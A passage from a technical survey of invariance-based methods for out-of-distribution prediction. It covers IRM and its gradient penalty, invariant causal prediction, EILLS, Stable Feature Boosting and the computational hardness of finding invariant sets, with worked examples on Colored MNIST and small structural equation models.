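Suppose the training environments have θ = −0.15 and θ = −0.05. The average loss is 0.461 for X₂ and 0.47 for X₁, so a learner that picks the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss, as IRM does, picks X₂. At θ = 0.3, X₂ is almost always 0 and its loss is 0.497, barely better than guessing. More training environments with negative θ would not help, because almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor in this family, and the learner would still pick X₂ from among them.

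*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* gives a similar warning for structural equation models. The paper states conditions under which predicting from one set of features, the "stable blanket", gives the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor. It then constructs a case where an existing selection rule, which keeps the candidate set with the lowest loss on held-out training data, chooses a set with higher worst-case risk.

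The example from Kamath and colleagues also shows a weakness of worst-case risk: it can rank two predictors equally even when one has lower loss in every environment. The predictor 0.3(X₁ + X₂) is not invariant, and its loss is 0.44 + 0.09θ, which is lower than that of either invariant predictor in every environment of the family. But as θ approaches 1/3, its loss approaches 0.47, so its worst-case risk equals that of 0.3·X₁.

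### From training environments to the whole perturbation set

Koyama and Yamaguchi's theorems describe the best predictor for someone who knows which representations are equipredictive over all of F. A learner knows only which ones pass in the training environments. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, close this gap under certain conditions. They study a learner that considers every continuous Φ with the same P_e(Y|Φ) in all training environments, and picks the predictor with the lowest total training risk. They split the input into X₁ and X₂, and let F contain every distribution with a given P(Y|X₁). Under squared error, the learner's predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if:

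- every Φ that is equipredictive over the training environments is also equipredictive over F;
- the training data, taken together, cover all possible values of X₁;
- Φ has more dimensions than X₁;
- P(Y|X₁) has a continuous density.

For class labels and cross-entropy, the last condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible for every value of X₁. The theorem therefore does not cover tasks in which the animal's shape fully determines the label.

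Unlike earlier analyses of IRM, the theorem doesn't require a structural equation model or linear relationships, but it does require a very large F. For every environment, F contains another in which X₂ is independent of everything else, so X₁ satisfies the controllability condition automatically. F also ensures that no equipredictive Φ depends on X₂. Suppose that, for some fixed value of X₁, Φ differs between two values of X₂, a and b. F contains an environment in which X₂ is a when Y is in some range and b otherwise, and another with a and b swapped. Given the same value of Φ, Y is certainly in the range in one environment and certainly outside it in the other, so Φ is not equipredictive. Every equipredictive representation is therefore a function of X₁, which is Koyama and Yamaguchi's second assumption.

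The first condition on the list is the hardest to meet. Liu and colleagues give an example with cats and dogs, in which a photographer's signature predicts "cat" in one training environment and "dog" in the other. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is unstable. But the background predicts the right animal 90% of the time in both, so the comparison doesn't show that it is unstable too, although F contains environments where it predicts the wrong one. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has found which training environments would satisfy the condition for their F. They also assume that the learner solves its optimisation problem exactly, which practical versions of IRM don't do.

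### The cost of ignoring unstable features

The size of the possible shift determines whether an unstable feature is worth keeping. A simple case, based on an example in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), has one feature, which is an effect of Y:

X ← Y + noise + μ

Let Y and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, and let μ be 0 in training. The best predictor in training is X/2. After a shift of μ, its mean squared error is 0.5 + μ²/4. The only invariant predictor always predicts 0, and its error is 1. The invariant predictor has the lower error only if |μ| is greater than about 1.41.

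If a learner knows that the shift is at most M, it can do better than both. The linear predictor with the lowest worst-case error is X/(2 + M²), and that error is 1 − 1/(2 + M²). For M = 2, the predictor is X/6 and its worst-case error is 0.83. Ignoring X is optimal only in the limit of unbounded shifts. Anchor regression, mentioned in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, is worst-case optimal for a class of bounded shifts.

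*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* also has an example with several causes of Y and one effect. If the mean of the effect shifts far enough, a model that uses only the causes is the best choice. But the equation for the effect can change so that the effect becomes more useful for predicting Y. Then a model that includes the effect and was trained on the original data can have an error of 0, while any model without the effect has an error of at least 1.

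### Adapting unstable features without labels

In the test environment of Colored MNIST, a classifier that reverses the usual meaning of the colours beats one that uses shape, and a few labeled test images would reveal the reversal. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that unlabeled ones can be enough, under three assumptions. The stable feature must be equipredictive, it must be informative in the test environment, and it must be independent of the unstable feature among examples with the same label. The method, Stable Feature Boosting, works as follows on Colored MNIST:

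1. Give each test image a provisional label, drawn at random with the probabilities that its shape implies. An image with the shape of a 5 to 9 gets the label 1 with probability 0.75.
2. Work out how often these labels are right. For either true label, the answer is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.
3. Measure how the provisional labels vary with colour. Among red images, 40% get the label 1.
4. Correct for the errors in the provisional labels, using the formula below.
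5. Combine the evidence from shape and colour by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

The correction in step 4 is

P(Y = 1 | red) = (0.4 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.1

This is the true value, even though 37.5% of the provisional labels are wrong. The method recovers it because those errors depend only on shape, which is unrelated to colour among images with the same label. A red image with the shape of a 5 to 9 now has odds of 3 to 1 for the label 1 from its shape and 9 to 1 against it from its colour, so the probability that its label is 1 is 0.25. The denominator is also 0.25, which multiplies any sampling error in step 3 by four. If shape were less informative, the denominator would be closer to zero and would magnify the error more.

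| Method | Test accuracy on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% |
| IRM | 69.7% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, before adaptation | 70.6% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 72.1% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, after adaptation | 88.1% |
| ERM on labeled test images | 89.9% |

The method also reached 88.6% on synthetic data that violated the independence assumption, compared with 74.9% before adaptation, so the assumption may be stronger than necessary. The method needs a batch of images from the new environment and a stable predictor whose probabilities are accurate. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, it did about as well as the other methods once all were properly tuned.

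### Modelling the environment instead of removing it

If hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, there may be no stable feature to start from. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei give each environment its own random offset γ_e, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0:

E[Y | x, γ_e] = h(βᵀΦ(x) + γ_e)

Here β is a list of weights, unrelated to the β of the two-bit model, and h turns the sum into a prediction, such as a probability. A hospital that diagnoses a disease more readily has a higher offset γ_e. The learner fits Φ, β and the variance of the offsets together, then averages over the offsets to make predictions for a new hospital. This method is meant to give a low average risk over hospitals from the same population, not a low worst-case risk.

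Slavutsky and Blei measure what a representation discards by I(Y; X|Φ), the information about Y that the input still adds once Φ is known. They split it as follows:

I(Y; X|Φ) = I(Y; E|Φ) + I(Y; X|E, Φ) − I(Y; E|X)

The last term does not depend on Φ. Invariance methods push the first term towards zero, but this can raise the second, which is the information that the input would still add if the environment were known. In the two-bit model, let Φ be shape. If β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, colour is useless on average, so ignoring it does not raise the average log loss. If β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, ignoring colour raises the average log loss by 0.208 nats, more than the 0.131 nats of information that shape provides.

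The random-offset model beat ERM, IRM and risk extrapolation in all of the paper's experiments, but some of this evidence is weak. On two of the four tasks of predicting whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test, its accuracy was 0.828 and 0.866 with a spread of 0.000 across repetitions, which would also happen if it always predicted the more common class. It also came first on Camelyon17, where *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* found little difference between other methods. Slavutsky and Blei acknowledge that a single offset captures only some kinds of variation. For example, it can represent a hospital that diagnoses more patients overall, but not one where a symptom has the opposite meaning.

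## Why causes predict invariantly, and the search for them

The direct causes of Y are one place to look for an equipredictive representation. If nothing interferes with how Y is generated, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, whatever happens to the other variables.

The reason lies in the form of a structural equation model. The equation for Y is

Y ← f(direct causes of Y, noise)

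An intervention on a variable other than Y replaces that variable's equation and leaves Y's unchanged. It can make some values of Y's causes more common, or change how the causes relate to one another. But Y still depends only on its causes and the noise, and the noise has the same distribution as before, so Y's distribution given the values of its causes stays the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove this for linear models and extend it to nonlinear ones. Economists have discussed the idea since the 1940s under the name "autonomy".

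The argument holds only if the predictors include all the direct causes of Y. Suppose that Y ← A + B + noise and B ← A + noise. If A rises by 1, B tends to rise by 1, so Y tends to rise by 2, and a regression of Y on A alone has a coefficient of 2. In an environment where an intervention sets B at random, the same regression has a coefficient of 1. A regression on both A and B has coefficients of 1 and 1 in both environments.

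### Three regressions in one small model

Example 1 in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues is the small structural equation model from the first section, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ is noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. All the means are zero, so the regressions depend only on variances and covariances, which follow from the equations:

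- Var(X₁) = σ², Var(Y) = 2σ² and Var(X₂) = 2σ² + 1;
- Cov(X₁, Y) = σ², Cov(X₂, Y) = 2σ² and Cov(X₁, X₂) = σ².

With one input, the least-squares coefficient is the covariance with Y divided by the variance of the input. For X₁ that is σ²/σ² = 1, and for X₂ it is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1). With both inputs, the coefficients a₁ and a₂ must leave an error that is uncorrelated with each input:

a₁σ² + a₂σ² = σ²

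a₁σ² + a₂(2σ² + 1) = 2σ²

The first equation gives a₁ = 1 − a₂. Putting this into the second gives a₂ = σ²/(σ² + 1), so a₁ = 1/(σ² + 1).

| Inputs | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments, but its training error is more than ten times that of the other regressions. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments therefore relies almost entirely on the effect, X₂, with a coefficient of 0.9375 against 0.0625 for X₁. If an intervention then sets X₂ to one million, ERM's mean squared error rises to about 880 billion, while the error of the rule "predict X₁" is still 10 or 20. Valid interventions can make X₁ and X₂ arbitrarily large,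 so "predict X₁" is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk.

### Invariant causal prediction

In practice a learner usually has a list of candidate variables and doesn't know which of them cause Y. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, uses the argument in reverse. The full set of direct causes predicts invariantly, so a set of variables that fails to do so cannot be that set. The faster of their two versions works as follows:

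1. Take a subset S of the candidate variables and fit a linear regression of Y on S to the pooled data.
2. For each environment, test whether the residuals (the errors of the regression) have the same mean and variance there as in the rest of the data.
3. Accept S unless the test rejects equality at significance level α, for example 5%.
4. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
5. Output the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

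A variation on Example 1 shows why the last step takes an intersection. Let the noise in Y have variance 10 in both environments, and let only the variance of X₁ change, from 10 to 20. With enough data, the tests give these results:

| Subset | Coefficients in the two environments | Residual variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20 and 30 | reject |
| X₁ | 1 in both | 10 and 10 | accept |
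| X₂ | 0.952 and 0.968 | 0.952 and 0.968 | reject |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 in both | 0.909 and 0.909 | accept |

X₁ is the only variable in both accepted subsets, so ICP outputs X₁, which is correct. With 1,000 examples per environment, the test would usually miss the tiny difference for {X₂} and accept that subset as well. ICP would then output nothing, because no variable belongs to all three accepted subsets.

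The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable in its output is a direct cause of Y. If the true set of direct causes is among the accepted subsets, their intersection contains only direct causes. The test wrongly rejects the true set with probability at most α. The guarantee holds however many other subsets the method tests, because it depends only on the test of the true set.

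The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- no environment changes the equation for Y or the distribution of its noise;
- no hidden variable influences both Y and its observed causes;
- the relationship is linear, or the test can handle the form it takes;
- the variable that separates the environments is not an effect of Y.

ICP does not require the causal graph or a list of the variables the interventions changed, but the environments must differ. With a single environment, or with identical ones, the empty subset passes the invariance test, so the output is empty.

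### What the guarantee costs

Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods of causal discovery on simulated data from 100 kinds of random linear model. ICP included a false cause in at most about 5% of data sets, as guaranteed, while the error rates of the other methods reached 40% or more. But ICP was best at finding the exact set of causes for only 23 of the 100 kinds of model. LiNGAM, which relies on non-normal noise, was best for 54.

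They also tested ICP on yeast, using gene activity in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. For each target gene, they selected ten candidate causes in advance and tested subsets of at most three. ICP produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked against the data. In six of them, deleting the first gene pushed the second gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range. Random guesses are right 9.2% of the time, and the competing methods got one or two right out of eight. Eight pairs is a small sample, and when the researchers loosened the requirement for model fit, accuracy fell to 9 out of 21.

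ICP's output can be very cautious, as a study of 4,739 American school pupils shows. The target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree, and the two environments were pupils who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college and pupils who lived farther away. ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of the candidate variables. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had a clear effect.

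The number of subsets doubles with each added candidate, so 30 candidates have more than a billion subsets. Limiting subset size or first discarding unpromising candidates makes the search feasible, but the guarantee then also requires that no cause was discarded.

ICP fails differently when the noise level in Y changes between environments. In the original Example 1, the residual variance for X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects the true cause. With unlimited data it would reject the other three subsets too, and ICP would return no causes. Finite data can give a worse result. For X₂ alone, the residual variances around the pooled regression are 0.957 and 0.978. They differ by about 2%, while the sampling error in their ratio is about 6% with 1,000 examples per environment. The test would therefore usually accept X₂, and for the same reason it would accept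 X₁ and X₂ together. ICP would then return X₂, an effect, as the only cause. This doesn't contradict ICP's guarantee, which assumes that the noise in Y stays the same across environments.

Finally, the search requires someone to supply the variables. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the causal relationships in a photograph are between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. No subset of the pixels is the variable "shape of the animal", so a search over subsets cannot find it.

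### Least squares with an invariance penalty

Some of these problems come from testing the whole distribution of the residuals when only the coefficients matter for prediction. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, drop that test. Their method, EILLS, chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_e E_e[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ · Σ_{j: β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e ( E_e[(Y − βᵀX) · X_j] )²

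The first term is the squared error, summed over the training environments. The second is a penalty that measures how strongly the prediction error correlates with each variable the model uses, in each environment. The penalty is zero exactly when β is the best linear predictor from those variables in every environment, even if the spread of the errors differs between environments.

In the original Example 1, "predict X₁" has a penalty of zero and a total error of 10 + 20 = 30. Always predicting 0 also has a penalty of zero, but its error is 60. A rule that uses both variables can have an error of about 1.9, but its penalty cannot fall below about 0.18. EILLS therefore selects X₁ once γ exceeds about 160, although ICP rejects X₁.

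Fan and colleagues prove that a large enough γ recovers the true coefficients if, for every set of variables that includes a spurious one, the best coefficients differ between at least two environments. Two environments can be enough. With a suitable γ, the estimate converges as fast as ordinary linear regression does when no variable is spurious. But the penalty jumps as soon as a coefficient moves away from zero, so the minimum is hard to find by adjusting the coefficients in small steps. The guarantees hold only for the true minimum, and their algorithm finds it by a search that takes exponential time.

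### Why no fast search is likely

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the search is slow at least partly because the problem itself is hard. In a simplified version with only two environments, the learner knows the exact variances and covariances in each and must decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both.

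Checking whether one set of predictors is invariant takes only two regressions, but finding an invariant set is NP-hard. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard type of logic puzzle, into pairs of environments. A fast algorithm for finding invariant sets would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. The problem remains hard even when the data determine the right answer uniquely.

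Many statistical problems allow a way around this kind of obstacle, which is to use a fast method that predicts well but may not pick exactly the right variables, such as the lasso in regression. But Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error for the invariant model in general, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. Their result concerns the worst case, so typical data may be easier.

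They also propose an estimator that is fast to compute under extra assumptions. It adds a penalty of γ · Σ w_j |β_j| to the pooled squared error, where the weight w_j is larger if including variable j can make the predictions vary more between environments. Setting γ = 0 gives ERM, and a large γ gives the invariant model when the assumptions hold. Values in between keep part of an unstable feature's coefficient. The previous section showed that this can be the best choice if the possible shift is limited.

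### Where invariance and causation come apart

The blood marker in an earlier example was an effect of Y that was not spurious, and X₂ in the variation on Example 1 is another. X₁ and X₂ together have the same coefficients in both environments, and their error is 0.909, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. The pair is equipredictive if the equation for X₂ stays the same throughout the perturbation set. EILLS would keep both variables, since the pair has no penalty and a lower error. ICP would output only X₁. Its intersection step suits a scientist who is looking for causes, but it discards information that is useful for prediction.

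An effect X₂ of Y can even be equipredictive on its own if neither P(X₂|Y) nor P(Y) changes, because these determine P(Y|X₂) by Bayes' rule. For example, a symptom is equipredictive of a disease if the disease's prevalence and the symptom's rates among people with and without the disease are the same in every environment. In the variation on Example 1, X₂ is not equipredictive on its own because the change in X₁ alters P(Y).

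Conversely, a true cause can fail. Let H be a hidden variable with variance 1 that influences both X and Y:

X ← H + noise with variance v

Y ← X + H + noise

The regression of Y on X has the coefficient 1 + 1/(1 + v), because X also carries information about H. The coefficient is 1.5 if v = 1 and 1.25 if v = 3. X therefore predicts Y differently in the two environments, even though X is a direct cause of Y and the equation for Y has not changed. For such cases, Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test that looks for a coefficient c for which Y − cX has the same distribution in every environment. Here c = 1 passes, because Y − X is H plus noise. This test finds the causal effect but not the best prediction, and the search requires even more computation because ordinary regression cannot find c.

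### Do causal features predict better in new places?

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks with real tabular data, on subjects including health, employment, education and voting. Each task had separate training and test environments. Using published research and expert advice, they sorted the features by their relationship to the target:

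- "causal" features almost certainly influence the target, and the reverse is hard to argue;
- "arguably causal" features include these and any others that plausibly influence the target;
- "anti-causal" features are almost certainly effects of the target.

In the diabetes task, where the environments were racial groups, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and former smoking. Another 13 were arguably causal, such as obesity, and 6 were anti-causal, such as high blood pressure. The main comparison involved training about 42,000 models, which were selected by their accuracy in the training environments.

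| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both old and new environments, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features mostly just predicted the more common class | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new environment with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |
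| ICP named any causes at all | 1 of 6 |

The comparison with the strictly causal features is less informative than the first row suggests. In the two tasks based on intensive-care records, the causal models used 5 features and the full models used 7,491, so the causal models had very little information. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, and they did not beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of the features for each task. A few beat the full set, but only in the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill the question tested, which is clearly a cause.

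Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these data did not meet the conditions under which causal features should predict better. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps and found that many of the "causal" features had the least stable relationships to the target. For example, the relationships of place of birth and race to income shifted strongly. Many non-causal features had relationships to the target that hardly shifted, so leaving them out only lost information. They attribute the instability to wrong causal labels or unobserved causes.

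They support this with a simulation in which

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the "causal" feature, r is a list of "non-causal" ones, and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features does better if s stays at 1 in the test data, and the model with only x does better if s becomes −1. If x and r are independent, the break-even point is s = 0.5, so r is worth using until its influence has fallen by half. However, r helps to generate y in this equation, so it is also a cause. The simulation therefore shows that stable features beat unstable ones, but it doesn't show that causes beat non-causes.

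Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal relationships themselves are often local. Smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but they did much less in California. This explanation is hard to distinguish from Machlanski and colleagues' explanation, because the effect of class size may depend on something unrecorded, such as the supply of good teachers. Under either explanation, P(Y | observed causes) differs between environments, so selecting the causes does not produce an equipredictive representation.

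## Invariant risk minimisation: from a constrained problem to a gradient penalty

Invariant causal prediction searches through subsets of predefined variables, so it cannot be applied to pixels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead trains a neural network by gradient descent to learn a representation Φ. The training objective favours a Φ whose relationship to the target is the same in every training environment.

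### The two-level problem

Let w be the function that turns the features Φ(X) into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call it the classifier, even when the target is a number. With w∘Φ standing for "apply Φ, then w", the IRM problem is:

minimise Σ_{e in E} R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every e in E, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk in e than w.

Without the second line, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The second line excludes any Φ for which no single w is optimal in every environment. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with squared error, the best prediction from colour is 0.8·X₂ in the environment with β = 0.1 and 0.6·X₂ in the one with β = 0.2, so colour fails the constraint. Shape satisfies it, because the best prediction is 0.5·X₁ in both environments. A constant representation also satisfies it, with a best prediction of 0. The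 total risk is 0.75 for shape and 1 for the constant, so the IRM solution uses shape.

The constrained problem is hard to solve because its constraint contains a separate minimisation problem for each environment. Checking a single Φ requires finding the best classifier on top of it in every environment. Improving Φ by gradient descent also requires working out how each of those classifiers would change if Φ changed slightly, and training a network involves hundreds or thousands of such changes. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes the problem as highly non-convex, which means that gradient descent can end at a poor solution.

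### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version in several steps. They begin by replacing the constraint with a cost:

Σ_{e in E} [ R_e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ]

D measures how far w is from being the best classifier for Φ in environment e, and the number λ sets the weight of D relative to accuracy. Gradient descent needs a D that changes smoothly with Φ and w.

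For a linear w and squared error, the best classifier in each environment is an ordinary least-squares regression on the features, with coefficients w_e given by a formula. Example 1, the small model in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows why D should not be the squared distance between w and w_e, although that is an obvious choice. Let the features be X₁ and c·X₂, so that c controls how much of the spurious variable the representation keeps, and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is X₁. D should be zero at c = 0 and grow as c moves away from zero.

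With σ² = 10, the regression on X₁ and X₂ has coefficients of 0.091 and 0.909. If X₂ is multiplied by c, its coefficient has to be divided by c to compensate. The squared distance is therefore

(1 − 0.091)² + (0.909/c)² = 0.826 · (1 + 1/c²)

As c shrinks towards zero, this distance grows without limit. At c = 0 the second feature disappears, its coefficient can be set to 0, and the distance drops to 0. The right answer is thus an isolated point surrounded by arbitrarily large penalties, and gradient descent would move away from it towards large values of c, where the penalty is small. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero as c grows, but in this example it levels off at 0.826. They also tried regularising the regression heavily, but that didn't solve the problem.

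The formula for w_e involves inverting a matrix, and that division is what causes the jump. The alternative is to skip the division and check directly whether w satisfies the equations that define a least-squares solution, known as the normal equations. They require the prediction error to be uncorrelated with every feature:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖ E_e[ Φ(X) · (wᵀΦ(X) − Y) ] ‖²

This is zero exactly when w is optimal in e. In the example, the error of "predict X₁" is the noise in Y, which is uncorrelated with X₁ and has a covariance of 10c with c·X₂. The penalty is therefore 100c², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

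| c | Distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

EILLS, the penalised least-squares method from the previous section, uses the same kind of correlation between errors and inputs.

### Fixing the classifier at 1

A learner could shrink the new penalty almost to nothing without removing any spurious feature. Multiplying every feature by 0.001 and every coefficient in w by 1,000 leaves the predictions and their errors unchanged, but it makes the covariance between the errors and the features a thousand times smaller and the penalty a million times smaller.

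Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by choosing w in advance and training only Φ. This doesn't reduce the range of possible predictors, because any rescaling or other invertible change to w can be made in Φ instead. One permitted choice is w = (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the prediction depend only on the first feature. Φ can then output just that one number, with w = 1, so Φ is the whole predictor. They point out an apparent paradox here, since it seems unlikely that checking one number could replace checking all linear classifiers.

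For linear models, their Theorem 4 shows that it can. Let the predictor be vᵀx, a weighted sum of the inputs, and let each risk be convex and differentiable. Some linear Φ and a w that is optimal on it in every environment combine to give the coefficients v if and only if

vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e

The gradient ∇R_e(v) contains the slope of the risk with respect to each coefficient. Its product with v is the slope in the direction that scales all the coefficients by the same factor. So the condition means that multiplying all the predictions by the same number would not lower the risk in any environment. Other changes, such as moving weight from X₁ to X₂, might still lower it.

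If w is optimal on Φ in every environment, then scaling w, which scales v, cannot lower the risk in any of them. Conversely, if scaling v cannot lower the risk in any environment, we can take Φ to be the single feature vᵀx. Then w is a multiplier on that feature, and w = 1 is optimal in every environment.

With squared error, the condition for each environment is a quadratic equation, and its solutions form an ellipsoid that passes through v = 0. In Example 1, with coefficients v₁ and v₂, the equation is

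σ² · (v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂) + v₂² = 0

If this holds for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the bracket and v₂² must each be zero. That leaves two solutions, "predict 0" and "predict X₁". The first has a total squared error of 60 and the second 30, so minimising the risk selects "predict X₁", the causal rule.

Because the solutions are separate points, the penalty rises above zero somewhere on every path between them. With a large λ, the objective has a dip near each solution, and training that starts close to "predict 0" can get stuck there. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the problem is still non-convex and sensitive to the starting point.

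### The IRMv1 objective

The last step extends the penalty beyond squared error. When w is a single number, the violation of the normal equations is the derivative of the risk with respect to w (for half the squared error, exactly so). That derivative exists for any differentiable loss. The result is IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_{e in E} [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ]

If Φ has several outputs, such as one score per class, the same w multiplies all of them. In classification with cross-entropy loss, Φ outputs log-odds, and multiplying them by a number above 1 makes every prediction more confident. The penalty is then large if making the predictions more or less confident would reduce the loss in an environment.

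*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reaches the same objective more directly. It replaces "w minimises the risk" with "the gradient of the risk with respect to w is zero", restricts w to a single number, and moves the condition into the objective. The replacement is exact only if the risk is convex in w, which holds for a linear w with squared error or cross-entropy, even when Φ is a deep network.

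Setting λ = 0 gives ERM. As λ goes to infinity, IRMv1 approaches scalar IRM, which requires the derivative to be exactly zero in every training environment. This requirement is too strict for a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments in which scalar IRM finds the shape predictor, and changed the flip rates by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. Scalar IRM then predicted 0 for every input. A finite λ tolerates these small differences.

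### The penalty for a small predictor

In the two-bit model with half the squared error, the derivative in the penalty is

E_e[ Φ · (Φ − Y) ] = E_e[Φ²] − E_e[Φ·Y]

Take the predictor 0.7·X₂, which uses only colour. Its square is always 0.49. The average of X₂·Y is 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. The derivatives are therefore:

- for β = 0.1, 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.07;
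- for β = 0.2, 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.07.

The negative sign means that larger predictions would lower the risk in the first environment, where the best multiple of X₂ is 0.8. In the second environment, the best multiple is 0.6, so smaller predictions would lower the risk. The value 0.7 is optimal in neither environment, and the penalty is 0.07² + 0.07² = 0.0098. For the shape predictor 0.5·X₁, the derivative is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

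| Predictor | Derivative, β = 0.1 | Derivative, β = 0.2 | Penalty | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour only, 0.7·X₂ | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0098 | 0.51 |
| ERM, both bits | −0.042 | 0.042 | 0.0036 | 0.436 |
| Shape only, 0.5·X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The ERM predictor's risk is 0.314 lower than the shape predictor's, and its penalty is only 0.0036. The shape predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 87. Even then, some predictor between the two may have a lower objective than either, so λ has to be much larger before the solution is close to pure shape. This is why experiments with IRMv1 often use values of λ in the tens of thousands.

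### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

Large datasets are usually processed in minibatches, small random samples of the data. The average of a minibatch's derivatives is an unbiased estimate of the true derivative, but its square is on average larger than the true square by the variance of the estimate, because squared errors are never negative, so they don't cancel out.

The bias can be as large as the penalty being estimated. For the shape predictor, the derivative for a single example is −0.25 when shape matches the label and 0.75 when it doesn't, with mean 0 and variance 0.1875. The true penalty is therefore 0, but with minibatches of 100 the squared estimate averages 0.0019. ERM's true penalty is 0.0018 in each environment.

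The remedy that Arjovsky and colleagues use is to draw two separate minibatches from the same environment and multiply their derivatives together. The two random errors are independent, so they cancel on average, and the product is an unbiased estimate of the squared derivative. (It can be negative for a particular pair.) In pseudocode:

```
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
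        draw two separate minibatches A and B from e
        gA = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on A, at w = 1
        gB = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on B, at w = 1
        total = total + mean loss of Φ on A and B + λ · gA · gB
    change the weights of Φ to reduce total
```

The value of w never changes; w exists only so that the program can take a derivative with respect to it. The program must then differentiate that derivative with respect to the weights of Φ, which standard software does automatically. The sample program in the paper applies this procedure to a version of Example 1 for 50,000 steps. It multiplies the error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which amounts to λ = 100,000.

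### The synthetic regressions

The first experiment enlarges Example 1 to ten causes and ten effects of the target, with random coefficients. Arjovsky and colleagues varied three things, which gives eight set-ups:

- The learner receives either the 20 variables themselves or a scrambled version, in which each input is a mixture of causes and effects.
- A hidden ten-dimensional variable either influences the causes, the target and the effects, or has no influence.
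- Either the noise in Y or the noise in the effects changes between environments.

Each environment has a number e that sets the scale of the changing noise, and the three training environments have e = 0.2, 2 and 5. *Invariant Risk Minimization* compares IRMv1 with ERM and ICP, using 1,000 samples per experiment and the environment with e = 5 to choose λ. It measures the squared error of the coefficients on the causes and the size of the coefficients on the effects, which should be zero.

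They report that IRM estimated the coefficients on both causes and effects most accurately in all eight set-ups, with errors that were in most cases orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. The paper plots these results as bars on a logarithmic scale and gives no table of values. ICP was conservative, as in its other applications. It rejected most of the variables, so its coefficients were small on the effects but badly wrong on the causes.

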